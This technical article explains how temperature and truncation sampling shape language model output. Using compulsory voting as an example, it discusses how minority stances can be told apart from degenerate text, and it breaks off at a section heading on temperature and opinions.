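# Telling minority viewpoints from noise in permissively sampled language model text

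## How sampling works and where the problem arises

A large language model is a neural network that computes how a text is likely to continue. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Given the text so far, the model assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A short program called the sampler draws one token at random from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the sampler draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

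A finished text therefore has a probability too, the product of the probabilities of its draws:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each sampled token influences every later one, so a single unlikely token can change the rest of the text. For example, a model may nearly always answer no when asked whether voting should be compulsory. An unlikely token early in its answer may lead it into a reasoned defence of compulsory voting, or into nonsense. Both texts are improbable, and their probabilities alone are not enough to tell them apart.

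A text's stance is the position it takes on a question, regardless of wording. A minority stance is one that appears rarely in a model's samples, however many people hold it. For example, a model might defend compulsory voting in only one answer out of twenty, even though it is the law in Australia.

### Temperature and truncation

Temperature and truncation can each change the distribution before a token is drawn. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the draw to a dart landing on a line of pieces, one per token. Temperature resizes the pieces, while truncation removes the smallest ones and stretches the rest to fill the gap.

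Temperature, written T, divides every score before the conversion to probabilities. If z is the score of a token v, then

$$P_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u/T)}$$

At T = 1 the distribution stays as the model computed it. As T falls towards 0 the sampler ends up always taking the most probable token, which is greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit every token becomes equally likely, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The order of the tokens never changes. Suppose a model has written "Voting should be" and, unrealistically, has only six tokens to choose from ("left" would begin something like "left to the citizen"):

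| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| voluntary | 74.6% | 50% | 33.1% |
| optional | 18.7% | 25% | 23.4% |
| left | 4.3% | 12% | 16.2% |
| compulsory | 1.9% | 8% | 13.2% |
| easier | 0.5% | 4% | 9.4% |
| purple | 0.03% | 1% | 4.7% |

Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 makes the dissenting word "compulsory" about 1.7 times as likely and "purple" almost five times as likely. The least probable tokens always gain the most in proportion, regardless of what they mean.

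Truncation deals with the tail, here the low-probability part of the token distribution. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the general form. Every rule picks an allowed set of tokens, sets the probability of all others to zero and divides the survivors' probabilities by their sum. The rules differ in how they pick the set. On the six tokens at T = 1:

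- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, "voluntary", "optional" and "left" survive and rise to 57.5%, 28.7% and 13.8%. The only word that opens a yes has gone.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9 the first three reach only 87%, so the set takes in "compulsory" as well and stops at 95%.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a fixed fraction as probable as the top one. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.1 the threshold is 5%, and the same four tokens survive as under top-p.
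- A probability floor keeps every token above a fixed probability, whatever the others look like. With a floor of 2%, only "purple" drops out.

Temperature can change these sets. If the sampler applies T = 2 before truncating, top-k still keeps three tokens, but top-p now keeps five, and both min-p and the floor now keep "purple". Truncating first avoids this. La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, does so by default. Two people who report "min-p 0.1 at temperature 2" may therefore have sampled from different distributions if their samplers applied the steps in different orders.

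No single rule is always the loosest. Hewitt and colleagues point out that after "My name", the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 leaves nothing else, while a probability floor of 0.0003 also admits "was". After "The", thousands of words are plausible, and the floor is the rule that cuts too much. Min-p does well in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a sentence about the refraction of a rainbow's light in which "light" has a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, that probability falls to 34.4%. Top-p then still admits "water" and "moisture", while min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight".

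Newer rules are designed to keep the text coherent at any temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) places its cut where the sorted scores drop sharply, a point that does not change with T. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) sets the threshold at the sum of the squared probabilities, so the user has nothing to tune. On the six tokens, that sum is 33.5% at T = 1, so only "voluntary" survives, and 21.9% at T = 2, which adds "optional". The rule excludes both "purple" and "compulsory" at both temperatures.

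### The unreliable tail

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after comparing ways of sampling from GPT-2. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and compared their statistics with those of human writing. With greedy decoding, 74% of passages ended in a loop, against 0.28% of human ones. Sampling from the full distribution at T = 1 stopped the looping but produced gibberish, such as a "umidauda migration" in a continuation about stranded whales.

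Their main yardstick was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, per token, under a model. Human text scored 12.4, greedy text 1.5 and untruncated samples 22.7. Top-p at 0.95 came to 13.1, close to the human figure. Holtzman and colleagues blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each improbable, which together take up more of the probability than they should. (Training leaves a little probability on almost every word, whether or not it fits.)

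The arithmetic behind the complaint still applies, although GPT-2 is obsolete. If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a word like "purple", a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one such word. If the chance per draw is 0.1%, the text still has an 18% chance of containing one.

### When a setting is permissive, and who wants one

Permissive sampling means drawing with a temperature so high, or truncation so loose, that unlikely words come up often. No single number marks the boundary, because models differ in how high a temperature they tolerate. The usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa, who ran thirteen models with downloadable weights at 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 without truncation. On a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, six of the models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3, while the other seven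 lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because more of their texts ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, not because wrong answers became more common. Two samples from Llama-3.1-8B open with orderly reasoning and end as strings of unrelated word fragments. A longer test on three models showed that the sturdier ones also collapse by a temperature of 2.0. The study covered only questions with one right answer, not opinions or open-ended writing.

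People accept the risk because they want variety. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of drawing many answers and keeping the best by some measure, which is pointless if the answers are all alike. Nguyen and colleagues consider fiction, where a story can go many ways. Researchers who want to know which positions a model can take also need variety, because a stance with a probability of 4% will seldom appear in a handful of cautious samples.

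Some commercial models no longer let users choose the sampling settings. According to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page, the model ignores any custom temperature, top-k or top-p, and Google asks developers to remove these settings from their code. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for an Anthropic model. Researchers outside these companies will increasingly have to study permissive sampling on models they can run themselves.

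### How texts break

Degenerate text is output that is off topic, self-contradictory, repetitive or incoherent. The categories follow Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, who had ten paid readers mark the faults in each of about 1,300 paragraphs. Asked whether voting should be compulsory, a model might produce any of these:

- Off topic: "Many voters own dogs. A terrier needs an hour's walk a day."
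- Self-contradictory: "Nobody should have to vote, and the state should fine everyone who stays at home."
- Repetitive: "Voting is a right, and as a right it is a right, which makes it a right."
- Incoherent: "Yes, because the ballot is older than its own Tuesday."

Permissive settings do not produce all four equally. In GPT-3's text, Dou and colleagues found that more random sampling brought more off-topic passages and less repetition. Repetition can still occur in newer models at cautious settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that a temperature below 1.0 may cause looping. The smallest model Dou and colleagues studied, GPT-2 Small, contradicted itself less than most of the others, apparently because its text seldom stayed coherent long enough to make a point and then reverse it.

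The scheme's off-topic category also covers text that contradicts the prompt, so it can count dissent as an error. This is reasonable for a news story, since a headline about record growth should not lead into a report of a slump. But if the prompt is "Voting should be compulsory", a clear argument against compulsion is also marked as an error. *For Generated Text, Is NLI-Neutral Text the Best Text?* (2023) applied an automatic contradiction classifier to the same data and found that, under high randomness, text that contradicted its prompt was more often off topic or incoherent. Part of that link exists because the scheme defines contradiction as off topic. Phrasing the prompt as a neutral question avoids this problem.

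Human labels are also noisy, because careful readers looking for errors mark some in sound prose. Dou and colleagues rechecked a sample of the marked faults and estimated that 48% of those in GPT-3's best text were real, compared with only 9% of those in human-written news.

### Cutting tokens and discarding texts

A quality filter is any rule that discards or ranks finished samples by a score, such as perplexity. Troshin and colleagues computed perplexity with a second model as a proxy for how noisy their samples were, and adding a cut-off to such a score would create a filter.

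Truncation acts earlier than a filter and with far less information. When top-k removes "compulsory" after "Voting should be", it rules out every text that would have continued from that word, including careful arguments as well as babble. A filter has the complete text and could in principle keep the arguments and drop the babble, but whether it does depends on the score it uses. The losses from the two methods also add up, since a filter can't restore a text that truncation prevented.

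A filter that checks only whether a text ends properly can pass inaccurate text. At temperature 1.3, only 19 of 150 multiple-choice answers from Llama-3.1-8B ended with the answer sentence the prompt asked for. La Rosa found that those 19 were exactly as accurate as greedy decoding on the same questions, but for another model, Hermes-3-8B, the answers that ended properly were 16 points less accurate than greedy decoding.

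### A thousand answers

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a model "Should voting be compulsory?" 1,000 times at a permissive setting and sorts the answers without error, labeling degenerate ones "broken".

| | Yes | No | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 40 | 900 | 0 | 940 |
| Broken | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 60 | 920 | 20 | 1,000 |

Yes is the minority stance. Its minority share, the fraction of coherent samples that take it, is 40 out of 940, or 4.3%. Counting every text that can be read as yes would give 6%. The broken texts favor neither answer, but because yes is rarer, they make up one in three of the yes answers and only one in 46 of the no answers. A reader who sees a yes therefore has good reason to suspect noise, even though most yes answers are coherent.

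Coherence alone does not show which of the yes answers reflect a learned view, meaning a stance that comes from structure the model acquired in training rather than from an accident of the draw. Some of the 40 coherent answers might have started with a stray draw of "compulsory", which the model then completed fluently because it continues whatever text is already there. Some of the 20 broken answers may have begun as a real argument for compulsory voting and become incoherent halfway, as the Llama samples did. The number of answers that reflect a learned view could therefore be above or below 40.

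Filtering out the broken text also changes the number of yes answers. A perfect filter removes all 60 broken answers, and the yes count falls from 60 to 40 even though no coherent dissent is lost. A bad filter could also discard 60 answers by removing the 20 broken ones that say neither yes nor no and all 40 coherent defences of compulsory voting. Both filters leave 940 answers, but the 20 that still read as yes after the bad filter are all broken.

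## Why unlikely text contains both valid alternatives and errors

Truncation makes sense only if the tokens it removes are mostly mistakes. Two older explanations of these mistakes, smoothing and the softmax bottleneck, both support cutting the tail of the token distribution. But later measurements show that the tail also contains a great many words that fit.

### Smoothing

Training lowers a penalty that, for each token of real text, equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that rules out a word and then meets it in the data does terribly, so the safe course is to leave a little probability on everything. Hewitt and colleagues write the result as a mixture:

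$$P_\theta(x)=\lambda P^*(x)+(1-\lambda)\,Q(x)$$

Here P* is the true distribution of the next word, Q is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is a number near 1, such as 0.8. If the vocabulary has 50,000 words and Q is exactly uniform, a word that could never come next still gets a probability of 0.2/50,000, or 0.000004. Each error is very rare, but together they can make up almost a fifth of all draws.

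Hewitt and colleagues show the damage smoothing can do to a 5-gram model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training data. Without smoothing, the model generated passable text about the controller of a small drone. When it was smoothed by mixing in a uniform distribution, its text became incoherent as soon as it sampled one stray word, because the last four words then formed a combination that never occurred in training and the model had no counts for it.

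On this account, any word to which the model assigns a probability above 0.000004 must have some true probability, so a sampler should keep it. Where nearly every word is improbable, such as after "The", the sampler should cut only words that are also improbable compared with the rest. Hewitt and colleagues' rule, eta-sampling, removes a word only if it is improbable by both standards. The second standard assumes that models estimate flat distributions better than peaked ones, which Hewitt and colleagues call their most tenuous assumption.

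If Q were uniform, every valid word would outrank every error, because it would get the same share of smoothing plus some additional probability. The right cutoff would then separate the two perfectly. The rules in use set much higher cutoffs, which can even cause degenerate text. When Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large prompts that ended in a repeated phrase, 47% of its continuations under top-p kept repeating it, compared with 23% under a probability floor.

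They also admitted that they could not tell which kinds of text, or which sources of language, truncation rules were blocking without anyone noticing. They warned that their own method might stop models from discussing topics and names that are already rare.

### The softmax bottleneck

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) traces some of the errors to the last step of the model's computation. The model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers. Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed list of d numbers, and the model scores the token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. GPT-2 XL has about 50,000 tokens, but d is only 1,600, so the scores cannot all vary independently. Two tokens with similar lists get similar scores in every context. The matrix of the model's log-probabilities has a rank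 of at most d + 1, while the true matrix may have a much higher rank.

After "Taylor", GPT-2 XL gives "Swift" a probability of 43%. It also gives 0.22% to the fragment "Sw", a doubtful continuation, and only 0.17% to "Hanson", a valid surname. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that "Sw" ranks so high because its embedding resembles that of "Swift". Since "Sw" is more probable than "Hanson", any probability threshold low enough to keep "Hanson" also keeps "Sw".

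They nevertheless prove that a threshold can guarantee something. Suppose the model never gives a token less than a fraction e^−δ of its true probability. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever the model wrongly adds to token i it has to take from the others, and none of those can lose more than a fraction 1 − e^−δ. Writing p̂ for the model's probabilities and p* for the true ones,

$$\hat p_i-p^*_i=\sum_{k\neq i}(p^*_k-\hat p_k)\le(1-e^{-\delta})(1-p^*_i)\le 1-e^{-\delta}$$

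The model can therefore assign a probability of at most 1 − e^−δ to a token whose true probability is zero. A sampler that keeps only tokens above this threshold will never draw such a token.

The guarantee is much weaker than it looks. If the model always gives tokens at least 90% of their true probability, the safe threshold is 10%, which in the six-word example removes "compulsory" along with "purple". A floor of 0.0003 would be justified only if the model gave every token at least 99.97% of its true probability. Even a token with a nonzero true probability can be nonsense. Finlayson and colleagues concede that it is unclear what the "true" distribution of a language is, and use the one behind internet text, which includes plenty of nonsense, as a stand-in.

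They also built a sampler that uses the tokens' lists as well as their probabilities. It works out which true distributions could have led a well-trained model to its output, and keeps a token only if all of them give it a nonzero probability. This rule does keep "Hanson" and drop "Sw". At cautious settings, it made text from all four sizes of GPT-2 statistically closer to human writing. But at one such setting, human raters had almost no preference, choosing its text in 48% of comparisons and the ordinary rule's in 47%.

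The rank bottleneck is probably not the main source of error. In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) compared the Pythia models' predictions with the frequencies of next tokens in their training data, then fitted a table with the same rank limit directly to the frequencies for about 84,000 contexts. This table matched the frequencies far more closely than any of the trained models did, so the limit allowed much better predictions than training produced. However, the real models had to make about 300 billion predictions, and the result might not hold at that scale. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that the limit does not stop a model from identifying the most likely token and its probability, so any harm must be to its predictions for less likely tokens.

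Izzo also found that the models did badly on frequent contexts with many possible continuations, where the tail contains the most valid alternatives. When Izzo compared separate training runs of the same model, the runs of the two largest models differed less from each other than from the data, so much of the error was systematic. A strange continuation that appears in every training run may therefore still be a mistake.

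A model can also fail to tell contexts apart. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple case with n equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct next step. The training data take the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, the same in every context, with probability p. A learner that cannot distinguish the contexts does best by giving the easy step probability p and each of the n other steps (1 − p)/n. With n = 10 and p = 0.3, each of the ten other steps gets 7%, though only one of them is right in any given context.

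### Valid and invalid tokens in one ranking

Top-k, top-p, min-p and probability floors all rank tokens by probability and differ only in where they cut the ranking. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) points out that when any two of these rules are applied to the same distribution, one always keeps every token the other keeps. They can therefore work well only if valid tokens rank above errors.

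Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, set out to measure this. They count a token as valid if at least one acceptable text continues from it, and define two properties a distribution may have:

- Order calibration: every valid token is at least as probable as every invalid one.
- Shape calibration: each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid texts that continue from it.

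Shape calibration is the stricter of the two because it gives invalid tokens no probability. It also makes all valid texts equally likely. That suits a request for random digits, but it is an odd ideal for opinions, because a stance would get more probability just for having more possible wordings.

They judge a cutoff by its precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and its recall, the share of valid texts that remain reachable. Suppose the six-word model ranked "purple" fourth, ahead of "compulsory" and "easier", and that equally many valid texts followed from each of the five sensible words. Keeping three tokens gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 60%. Keeping all six raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 83%, and no cutoff reaches 100% on both.

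To label a token, Banayeeanzade and colleagues forced the model to take it, let the model finish the text greedily, and had a second language model score the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. They counted a token as valid if the text met a threshold of 9 on all three. Some of their results for Qwen3.5-35B, which was writing a story that began with "In":

| Rank | Token | How the text began | Score |
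|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2045 | In 2045, the last library | 10 |
| 201 | Obsidian | In Obsidian City, the streetlamps | 10 |
| 208 | eeded | Ineeded to write a story | 7 |
| 507 | ebriated | Inebriated by the scent of rain | 10 |
| 10,002 | Eco-Station | In Eco-Station 42, the last human | 10 |
| 23,606 | gone | In gone, the clock struck thirteen | 7 |
| 42,273 | cartoons | In cartoons, the sky is always blue | 10 |

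As the cutoff moved down one such ranking, precision fell sharply over the first ranks, while recall was still rising slowly tens of thousands of ranks down. Any cutoff strict enough to exclude the error "Ineeded" also excludes the valid but unlikely image of an inebriated streetlamp.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues then ran ten trials on open-ended requests, such as stories, jokes and poems, and tracked up to three consecutive tokens. Even the best possible cutoff excluded valid continuations or admitted errors, and the trade-off got worse with each further token. They examined 14 models in all and found the same two kinds of miscalibration across model families. Across nine sizes of Qwen, Llama and Olmo models, the overall trade-off improved slightly in larger models, but recall at 80% precision stayed low and did not rise steadily with size. Each of these averages is based on only three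 requests, so small differences between models mean little.

To measure how much cutoffs reduce variety, the researchers built an oracle filter that allowed only tokens labeled valid for the first two steps, then let the model generate the rest normally. They measured variety by embedding diversity, the average distance between texts after another model has converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The oracle scored 0.40. Among settings that kept at least 80% of texts valid, the best top-k setting scored 0.33, the best min-p setting 0.29 and the best top-p setting 0.25. The spread around each figure was about 0.11 to 0.15, larger than the gap between the oracle and top-k. The oracle also drew evenly from about 1,000 valid first tokens when it moved to the second step, so part of its lead may come from the even draw rather than from better separation of valid and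 invalid tokens.

### How far to trust the labels

The judge was Qwen3.5-35B, one of the models under test. Its instructions were to be strict and nitpicky and to mark down any non-English text. On 100 texts, it agreed with human labels 80.9% of the time. GPT-5.4, following the same rule, agreed with the judge only 73.4% of the time. The sentence "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8 and therefore counted as an error, although a human editor might accept it in a surreal story.

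Labeling errors can produce the pattern the study reports, because a judge that mislabels tokens at random will make even a perfectly ordered ranking look mixed. The greedy completions are a smaller concern, since the results hardly changed when the researchers sampled ten continuations per token instead.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues avoided using a judge by choosing tasks whose valid answers they could list in full. In one, they asked Llama-3.1-8B to name a US state at random. At each step, they set the cutoff to keep as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, without using which tokens were valid, and combined it with a range of temperatures. This reached a perfect score on both validity and diversity, so the model had ranked the valid tokens first, which means order calibration held. The ordinary cutoff rules fell short only because they kept too many or too few tokens.

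The same cutoff did worse when the model had to produce random digits that satisfied a condition on their sum. The labels in that task are exact, so a judge's errors can't explain the mixing of valid and invalid tokens. A plausible reason for the difference is that the last digit is valid only if it adds up correctly with the others, whereas a state's name is valid regardless of the rest of the answer. A one-word answer to "Should voting be compulsory?" probably resembles the states task, and an essay on the question probably resembles the story. The probability of a rare stance is therefore easier to measure in the one-word answer, though that answer gives no reasons for the stance.

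### How small losses add up

A cutoff that loses few valid continuations at each step can still lose nearly all valid texts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this by treating the precision of a whole text as the product of the precisions at each step, and likewise for recall. Taking minus the logarithm turns these products into sums of losses. They call a step hard if every cutoff with a precision loss of at most η has a recall loss of at least ρ. If a text has m hard steps and a fraction q of the sampler's texts must be valid, then

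$$\text{recall}\le\exp\left(-\rho\left(m-\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\eta}\right)_{+}\right)$$

where the plus sign means that a negative bracket counts as zero. The requirement on validity acts as a budget. The total precision loss cannot exceed ln(1/q), so only ln(1/q)/η of the hard steps can afford a loose cutoff. Each of the others loses at least ρ.

Suppose that at least 80% of sampled texts must be valid. Suppose also that at each hard step, a strict cutoff excludes 10% of the valid continuations, while a looser one that keeps more of them produces an error more than 5% of the time. Then at most four steps can use the loose cutoff. In a text with 50 hard steps, the other 46 must use the strict one, which leaves less than 1% of the valid texts reachable.

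Two caveats weaken this result. The proof assumes that the sampler draws evenly from the tokens it keeps, but real samplers favor the most likely ones, so a generous cutoff harms their output less. Recall also counts each text separately, even though many of the lost texts may only reword the ones that remain.

Temperature has a similar problem even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume such a ranking, with probabilities that fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. High validity then requires a steep fall, which also concentrates the draws on the first few valid tokens. As the required validity approaches 100%, every step with at least two valid choices cuts diversity, the effective share of all valid texts that the sampler uses, at least in half. After ten such steps, diversity is below 0.1%. A steep distribution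 may also be why GPT-5.5 overwhelmingly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when the researchers asked it for a random city.

### What people write and samplers cannot

Human writing offers another test that needs no judge, because a word that a competent writer actually used is presumably valid. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, fed 5,261 passages of fiction, news and Wikipedia text to five open models and checked at every token whether a truncation rule would have allowed the writer's choice. Top-k with k = 10 excluded 18.1% of the tokens, and top-p at 0.9 excluded 8.0%. A second analysis of the same collections, with slightly different totals, compared more rules:

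| Rule | Tokens kept, on average | Probability removed | Human tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 86 | 8% | 8.8% |
| Eta-sampling, 0.0009 | 89 | 5% | 5.3% |
| Probability floor, 0.0003 | 91 | 4% | 4.2% |

The floor keeps only slightly more tokens than top-p at 0.9 but excludes less than half as many of the tokens that people chose, because it admits more tokens when more are plausible. If exclusions were independent, a rate of 8% per token would leave only 19% of 20-token sentences possible to generate. That share would be higher if exclusions cluster in difficult passages, as they may in practice.

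The last two columns of the table are almost equal, which means writers used the tail about as often as the models predicted. This is hard to reconcile with the older complaint that models give the tail too much probability. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that matching totals do not show that the models are well calibrated. A model could give the tail the right total probability and still spread it over the wrong words. A writer who uses the 3,000th most likely word has a reason to choose it, while a sampler may pick any word ranked near it.

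Top-k sampling excludes content words more often than function words. In a separate analysis of GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in nouns, verbs and other content words, compared with 12.0% of those in function words such as "the" and "of".

In *Lost in Sampling*, Awad, Conde and colleagues (2026) studied 100 less common words, ranked between 10,000th and 40,000th in frequency on the web, including "tyranny", "folly" and "petitions". For each word, they found ten passages in books published before 1919. They gave a model the text leading up to the word and checked whether the filter would have kept every token of the word. The Word Coverage Score is the share of these 1,000 cases in which it would have.

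Under the usual settings for six models, the score ranged from 0.059 to 0.230, and between 22% and 57% of the words were unreachable in all ten of their passages. These losses are far higher than those Garcés Arias and colleagues found because the test leaves out the easy words that make up most of any text. Further training to follow instructions lowered the average score from 0.290 to 0.277. The score fell from 0.173 to 0.059 in one small Gemma 4 model but rose in an older Gemma model.

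Awad and colleagues call the effect unintended censorship, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and a modern model can be expected to assign low probability to the vocabulary of old books. An author's word is also just one of several that would have fit, so a sampler that cannot produce "folly" may still produce "foolishness". Whether the missing words express different stances is a separate question.

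### When the most probable text is the broken one

A text's probability does not show whether it is good. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) explains why with a thought experiment. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2^100 equally good abstracts, and that a tiny fraction of the training examples instead contain one of ten bad outputs, such as an empty page. Each good abstract has a probability of about 2^−100. A bad output becomes the most probable text once the bad fraction exceeds 7.9 × 10^−30, even if the model has learned the data perfectly. With only 20 good abstracts, the bad fraction would have to exceed one third.

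An empty text can be a model's most probable output even though sampling would almost never produce it. Yoshida and colleagues searched for LLaMA-7B's most probable response to each of 1,000 prompts and found that it was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the exceptions were factual questions with one answer. For two versions of the model trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When the researchers fixed the output length in two smaller models, one for translation and one for stories, the most probable texts were nearly always good as long as the length allowed a full sentence.

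Other kinds of noise produce the least probable texts. If a writer misspells one word in ten at random, a 100-word story will contain ten errors on average, and only about one story in 38,000 will have none. Yet any clean story is more probable than any particular misspelled version of it. Noise can therefore make a text more or less probable than good texts, depending on how many forms the noise can take.

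Loops are a more familiar case of probable but broken text. Pipis and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. With greedy decoding, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating itself in 30% of its responses, compared with about 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. In a simple case that suggests why, the correct step is one of ten indistinguishable steps, each with a probability of 7%, while an easy step has a probability of 30%, so greedy decoding always takes the easy one. If the easy step is to restate the last fact, the model loops. A higher temperature mostly ends the loops, but the small model's answers stay longer than QwQ-32B's because it still gives the correct step too little probability.

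### What a token's probability can decide

For short answers from a known list, ranking tokens by probability may show which answers are valid. But in open-ended writing, probability cannot distinguish "compulsory" from "purple" if both have a probability of 1%. Multiplying the token probabilities over the whole text does not solve the problem. On a programming task, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found working and faulty programs mixed throughout the ranking by total probability.

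Separating valid alternatives from errors requires information beyond the text's probability. Finlayson and colleagues used the list of numbers that represents each token, and the oracle filter used a judge that had read the finished text. A judge can draw on far more information, but on contested questions its idea of a valid answer may include its own opinions. The judge in the oracle experiment was instructed to check whether each answer made sense and was factually correct. A judge with these instructions might mark down a coherent defence of compulsory voting because it disagrees with the premises. That experiment used requests for things like stories and poems, so the judge's 80.9% agreement with human readers is weak evidence of how it would treat an unpopular position.

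## Rare wording and rare stances

The word "tail" can refer to the unlikely end of three different distributions, over tokens, texts or stances. An unlikely token is one the model ranks low at a single step. An unlikely text is one whose token probabilities multiply to a very small number, which is true of almost any text longer than a sentence. An unlikely stance is one that appears in few samples, in any wording. Losing the token "folly" matters little if "foolishness" makes the same point, but losing "compulsory" may remove a whole stance.

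### The probability of a stance

If S(x) is the stance that a text x takes, the probability of a stance s is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that take it:

$$P(s)=\sum_{x\,:\,S(x)=s}P(x)$$

Texts that take no stance, including most degenerate ones, form their own group, so the groups' probabilities add up to one. Each group's probability depends on the prompt and the sampler's settings as well as the model.

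Suppose two answers of twenty tokens each take opposite stances on compulsory voting. The first rejects it in odd words, with a phrase about frogmarching people to a christening. Fifteen of its tokens have a probability of 50% each and five have a probability of 1% each, so the text's probability is about 3 × 10^−15. The second supports it in the style of a civics textbook. Its only unlikely token is "compulsory", at 8%, and the other nineteen have a probability of 50% each, so the text's probability is about 1.5 × 10^−7. The second text is 50 million times as probable as the first, although its stance is rarer. Rejection is the more common stance because many other texts also reject compulsory voting.

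Raising the temperature flattens the distribution over tokens, which can make a minority stance either more common or rarer. In the six-word example, going from T = 1 to T = 2 raised "compulsory" from 8% to 13.2%. But suppose a model can open its answer with any of 19 words. One leads to a yes and has a probability of 10%, while the other 18 lead to a no and have 5% each. At T = 1, 10% of answers are a yes. At T = 2 the figure falls to 7.3%, and at very high temperatures it approaches one in 19, or 5.3%, because the words become almost equally likely. Greedy decoding would always produce a yes, even though it is the minority stance, because the yes word is the most probable single word.

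Researchers can't add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so they draw samples and count. If a stance appears in 4% of answers, a sample of twenty will contain no example 44% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 74 answers.

### Forking tokens

In the textbook answer, everything after "compulsory" follows naturally from that word. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), use the term forking token for a token that would lead to a very different outcome if the sampler replaced it with another probable one. They looked for such tokens in the output of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, as follows:

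1. The model writes one answer, greedily for example, and the researchers record the most probable alternatives at every position.
2. At each position, they force each alternative in turn and let the model write 30 new endings. They use at most ten alternatives and ignore any below 5%.
3. A second model extracts the final answer from every ending.
4. They weight the answers by their probabilities, which gives a distribution over answers at each position.

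If w is the next token and a is a final answer, the distribution at position t is

$$o_t(a)=\sum_{w}P(w\mid x_{<t})\,P(a\mid x_{<t},w)$$

For stances instead of final answers, this is the probability of a stance given the text so far. At the first position, it is the stance's overall probability.

The formula also shows how much truncation at a fork can remove. Take the six words that may follow "Voting should be", and suppose that 95% of texts that continue from "compulsory" end up in favour of compulsory voting, as do 25% of those that continue from "easier" and 1% of those that continue from the three words that open a no (for example, "voluntary, some people say, but they are wrong"). The probability of a yes is then 7.6% + 1% + 0.9%, or about 9.5%. If top-k keeps only the three no words at this position, the probability falls to 1%, even if the sampler cuts nothing elsewhere.

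Bigelow and colleagues detect forks in two ways. They track the distribution along the written answer and test for sudden shifts, accepting a shift only if, given the data, it is at least nine times as probable as no shift. They also compare the answers that follow each alternative token with those that follow the original token, and count the alternative as a fork if the two distributions differ by more than a set distance. Combining the risk of drawing such an alternative at each step gives the probability that the sampler completes a text without drawing one.

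The analysis covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. Sudden shifts appeared in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of answers to a general knowledge exam, 7% of short stories and none of the answers about coin flips. The average chance of reaching the end without a fork was 13% to 33%, depending on the task. Some forks looked trivial. In a word problem about electricity use, an opening bracket changed the leading answer from $504 to $3,528.

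Bigelow and colleagues contrast this with human speech. A person who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, is unlikely to change the story to fit, whereas a language model might well do so.

None of the seven tasks asked for an opinion, so it is unknown how often forks separate stances. The 5% cut-off would also miss a fork at a word with a 4% probability, and a rare stance is likely to begin at such a word. Lowering the cut-off would use more tokens, and the method already uses about a million per answer.

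### What a higher temperature does to opinions

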